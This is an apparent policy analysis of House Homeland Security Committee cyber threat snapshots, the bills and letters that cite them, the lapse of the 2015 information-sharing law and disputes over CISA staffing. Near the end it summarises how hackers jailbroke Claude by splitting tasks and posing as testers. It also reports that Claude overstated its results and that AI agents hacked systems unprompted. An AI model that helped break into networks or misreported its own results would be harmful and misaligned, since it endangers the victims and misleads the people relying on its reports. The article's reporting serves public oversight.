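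### Figures without a source

If the third IBM label does belong to the chart, the claim about 44 states is the only one without a source. Its wording also varies: the front page refers to "major cyberattacks" on state and local governments in at least 44 states, while the release says 44 states "reported cyber incidents", which could include minor ones. MeriTalk repeated the stronger version, citing the snapshot. The entries for 2025 mention effects on governments in only four states: Nevada, Minnesota, Texas and, through the contractor Conduent, Wisconsin. The claim may well be true, since local governments are frequent victims, but readers have no way to check it.

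The House Homeland Security Committee gave sources for only some of the numbers in the first edition's release. It credited CISA with the findings that one in ten intrusions in 2023 came from improper access to credentials, that spear-phishing was the second most common method, and that ransomware attacks rose more than 70 percent from 2022 to 2023. It named no source for the 30 percent global rise in attacks on critical infrastructure, the ranking of government as the third most common target of ransomware, or the claim that healthcare breaches had affected one in three Americans.

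### Relying on security companies

The majority had good reasons to use company data. No public body counts every cyberattack, and many victims tell only the firm they hire to clean up. Private companies run most critical infrastructure, so a private security team usually sees evidence of an attack on it before the government does. Security companies also work across borders and publish quickly. Nozomi, for example, published its May and June counts soon after June ended.

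But each company sees only its own customers, who are not a random sample. If many manufacturers hire X-Force, manufacturing will rank high in its cases whether or not attackers favor it. The companies also gain when readers are worried. In its post on Iran, Nozomi assures subscribers to its threat feed that they are "covered". IBM, which sells security tools that use AI and automation, reports in its breach study that organizations using such tools extensively saved $1.9 million per breach.

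A commercial motive does not make the numbers false, and IBM does publish reassuring results. Its 2025 study found that the global average cost of a breach had fallen for the first time in five years, though IBM credited the fall to faster containment with AI-powered defenses. In most of the cases above, the companies stated whose breaches or attacks they had counted, but the committee's majority left that out. Including it would have taken little space. For example, "One company saw 28 Iranian attacks in May and June, up from 12" is shorter than the sentence the majority printed.

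## How the committee used the snapshots in bills, letters and hearings

The majority used the snapshots mostly to promote bills. Each release ends with three bills that committee Republicans had sponsored and the committee had already approved, and one bill appears in both. The majority also cited the 2024 snapshot when it announced a hearing in January 2025, and linked to the 2025 snapshot in a letter to the Commerce Department in November 2025. It got its detailed evidence on AI from other sources, chiefly an AI company.

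### The bills

In the 2024 release, the House Homeland Security Committee argued that attackers "do not always need sophisticated technology", only the right information and patience. It based this on CISA's findings about misused credentials and spear-phishing. The release also mentions that Russia used a botnet to spread propaganda on social media. This was probably the network the Justice Department disrupted that July. Its operators had used AI to invent profiles of Americans, but the release doesn't mention their use of AI.

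The Cyber PIVOTT Act would pay to train more defenders, a sensible response if the problem is patient attackers with ordinary tools. Students at community colleges and technical schools would get full scholarships for two-year degrees in return for a period of government service.

The snapshot gives less support to the second bill, which would examine whether certain foreign cranes at American ports have cybersecurity weaknesses. None of the 40 entries involves a crane, and the closest is a 2021 ransomware attack on a Massachusetts ferry operator. The list best supports the third bill, the Strengthening Cyber Resilience Against State-Sponsored Threats Act, which would set up a task force of several agencies and require a full report on how Chinese state-sponsored hackers target critical infrastructure. The obvious example supporting this bill is Volt Typhoon, which had been inside such systems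 for years.

A year later the House Homeland Security Committee argued for the China bill again, along with two others. The PILLAR Act would extend the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States apply for the money and must pass at least 80 percent of it to local governments. The majority argued that local governments often lack the money and specialists to defend themselves. It cited St. Paul, Minnesota, and Mission, Texas, which had both declared states of emergency after intrusions. The WIMWIG Act would renew the 2015 information-sharing law.

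| Bill | Sponsor | Release | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber PIVOTT Act | Mark Green | 2024 | Fund two-year cybersecurity degrees in return for government service | Committee approved it in September 2024; Green reintroduced it in February 2025 |
| Identifying Adversarial Threats at Our Ports Act | Carlos Gimenez | 2024 | Check foreign cranes at ports for weaknesses | Committee approved it in September 2024 |
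| Strengthening Cyber Resilience Against State-Sponsored Threats Act | Laurel Lee, then Andy Ogles | Both | Create a task force and require a report on Chinese hackers | House passed it in November 2025 |
| PILLAR Act | Andy Ogles | 2025 | Extend cybersecurity grants to state and local governments | House passed it in November 2025 |
| WIMWIG Act | Andrew Garbarino | 2025 | Renew the 2015 law through 2035 | Committee approved it unanimously in 2025; no House vote as of October 2026 |

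The majority did not connect any of these bills to AI in either release. The PILLAR Act does cover AI, because state and local governments could spend the grants on protecting systems that use AI. But the snapshot's only AI statistic is about a different problem, attackers who use AI against systems of any kind.

Bills that have not become law will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The grant program, at least, still needed a longer extension in November 2026, when Bennie Thompson, the likely next chairman, put it among his priorities.

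### Citations in letters and hearings

The hearing that the majority used the 2024 snapshot to announce took place on 22 January 2025, and its printed record is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *UNCONSTRAINED ACTORS* (2025). The announcement is the only known link between the snapshot and the hearing, and it does not show that any member or witness relied on the snapshot. No committee report or later testimony is known to cite either edition.

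The committee's use of the snapshots would be hard to trace, because the majority took their figures from other publications. A member who tells a hearing that Chinese activity rose 150 percent may have read the snapshot, but could just as easily have got the figure from CrowdStrike's report or from the company itself. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's tracking of hacking groups, testified at the January hearing. The House also has many reasons to hold hearings on cyberattacks, so a hearing held a few weeks after a snapshot is poor evidence that the snapshot led to it.

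The letter to the Commerce Department is better evidence because the link is in its text. It shows that the majority's staff treated the snapshot as a convenient reference for the general level of threat. There is no sign that the department acted on it.

In 2025 someone also submitted a copy of the first snapshot to a committee of the Oregon legislature, which still has it in its online files. One entry covers the 2023 attacks on the MOVEit file-transfer tool, in which thieves exposed the personal information of an estimated 3.5 million Oregon residents through the state's transportation department.

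### The shutdown and the 2015 law

The committee made its most political use of a snapshot in October 2025. The 2015 information-sharing law had expired at the end of September, and the government shut down the next day. The law shields companies from lawsuits over sharing details such as the address of a server hackers are using. It also protects them under antitrust law, because rivals who exchange information can otherwise look as if they are colluding.

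In the release, the majority argued that the shutdown and the lapse together were "significantly constraining" the government's ability to work with industry and defend networks while Chinese hackers were widening their attacks. Garbarino warned that less sharing "could create blind spots in our networks", and he told Senate Democrats to reopen the government.

The part about the shutdown is easy to accept, because CISA had planned to keep only about a third of its staff at work. But the snapshot has no evidence that either the shutdown or the lapse had exposed anyone. Its newest entry is the F5 intrusion, which the company discovered in August, while the law was still in force. Because the listed attacks came before the lapse, they can show that the threat was serious but not that the lapse made it worse. After one month, it was too early to tell whether it had.

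The blame was only partly fair. Senate Democrats did prolong the lapse by blocking a stopgap funding bill that would have briefly revived the 2015 law, because they were holding out for an extension of health insurance subsidies. But the main obstacle to a lasting renewal was Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, and the release doesn't mention him. Paul had canceled a committee session that was expected to take up the law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wanted an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

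Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, had sponsored two bipartisan bills to renew the law through 2035. The second, introduced during the shutdown, would have protected companies retroactively for what they shared during the lapse. Peters accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Paul had long been angry at the agency over its efforts to influence what social media companies removed. In the House, Democrats on Garbarino's committee had voted for his renewal bill. So although the parties disagreed about the shutdown, the dispute over the law was mostly between Paul and nearly everyone else.

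Congress revived the law when the shutdown ended on 12 November 2025, but only for a few months. The law has since lapsed a second time (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and Congress has relied on short extensions to keep it in force. The latest expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official, told Starks that Republican leaders might overrule Paul to pass the extension.

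All this seems to have had a modest effect on information sharing. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. A year after the first lapse, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were thinking of starting to share. His members had already chosen to share, so they may be harder to deter than others. Even so, the effect he described is much smaller than the blind spots Garbarino warned of.

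Daniel raised a point about AI and the law that the majority's release did not. He thought the law's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that the law would benefit from new ones. His example was distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. He wanted Congress to renew the current law for a medium term and update it during that time. A one-line extension in a funding bill keeps the law's protections in force but postpones the update.

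### The dispute over CISA's staff

Democrats instead blame the country's weakened defenses on the Trump administration's cuts to CISA, which had lost nearly a third of its staff. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, told Starks that the administration was "gutting CISA". She and Thompson made their statements in November 2026, a year after the snapshot, so they were setting out an agenda rather than answering the release directly. But their complaint is relevant to the majority's release, which attributes a "gap in federal cyber capacity" to the shutdown and the lapsed law and does not mention the staff cuts.

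Thompson also complained that the administration had ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where officials and companies could discuss threats under legal protection. The administration closed it in March 2025, seven months before the majority published a release calling for closer cooperation between government and industry. Its replacement was still not running in November 2026.

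Daniel's experience supports the Democrats on this point. He had noticed fewer alerts from CISA in the year since the law first expired, and he attributed this to less money and fewer people. He gave the same reason for a change at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it catalogs. Defenders use that detail to decide what to fix first.

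The two accounts are compatible, since an agency that has lost a third of its staff will cope worse with a shutdown. But the shutdown ended after six weeks, while CISA was still trying to rebuild its staff a year later, so the cuts better explain any lasting weakness. The majority's reasons for not discussing the cuts are a matter of judgment, but Cybersecurity Dive's *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (2026) reported that Republican lawmakers had largely ignored CISA's troubles and AI security, partly to avoid embarrassing the president. The criticism about AI is too harsh, at least for this committee, which took up the subject within weeks of the second snapshot.

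### Where the committee got its evidence on AI

On 13 November 2025, two weeks after the snapshot, Anthropic published a report on a spying operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a few of them. They got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be security testers.

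Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. AI played a much larger role than in any of the earlier cases. Claude sometimes overstated its results and reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. The evidence came from one company describing the misuse of its own product, and some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same group.

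On 26 November Garbarino and two subcommittee chairmen, Ogles and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, asked the heads of Anthropic, Google's cloud business and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify. Garbarino described the operation as the first in which a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system to carry out nearly all of an attack. The two subcommittees held a joint hearing on 17 December, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

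At the hearing, members could question the source, which they could not do with a snapshot. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, pressed Graham on why requests to look for weaknesses in a network had not set off an alarm at once. Graham explained how the hackers had deceived the model. Their exchange concerned an American company's safeguards, which neither snapshot covers. Republicans had presented the case chiefly as one about China. Both readings are reasonable, since a Chinese group ran the operation and an American product carried out most of it.

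The committee's attention to the subject continued in 2026 with a hearing on 4 June and, in July, a war game, an exercise in which players act out a crisis. Its long September report covered AI extensively. All of this came after the second snapshot, so the majority's limited interest in AI in October 2025 is a poor guide to its interest a year later.

### The change of majority

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The snapshots belong to the Republican majority's staff, and a new chairman would not have to continue them. Thompson did not mention the series when he described his plans to Starks. Republicans could keep publishing it from the minority, but they could no longer follow it with a hearing or a committee vote on their bills.

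If Democrats publish something similar, they will probably use it to make a different argument. Thompson wants to restaff CISA, extend the grants and give more help to poorly funded sectors, "especially water". The 2024 list already includes attacks on water utilities, and Democratic staff could cite them to argue that the administration should not have cut CISA, which helps defend those utilities. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats plan to investigate the cuts.

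AI would almost certainly get more space. Thompson wants CISA to support the secure development of AI as well as defense against its misuse. Other House Democrats want to go further. At an Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, they promised investigations and new rules for AI companies after a series of hacks by the companies' own models (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Maxwell Frost of Florida argued that companies whose models can hack must secure the systems they run. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fall short.

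Those hacks would not fit easily into the present format. When an entry names an attacker, it is usually a foreign government's hackers or a criminal group. In many of the recent cases, according to Johnson, nobody had asked the AI agent to break into anything. The main federal hacking law requires intent, so it is unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors using existing law, told the hearing that such incidents still "trace back to human decisions", because people set the goals, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. On that view, an entry for one of these hacks would have to name an American AI company as responsible.
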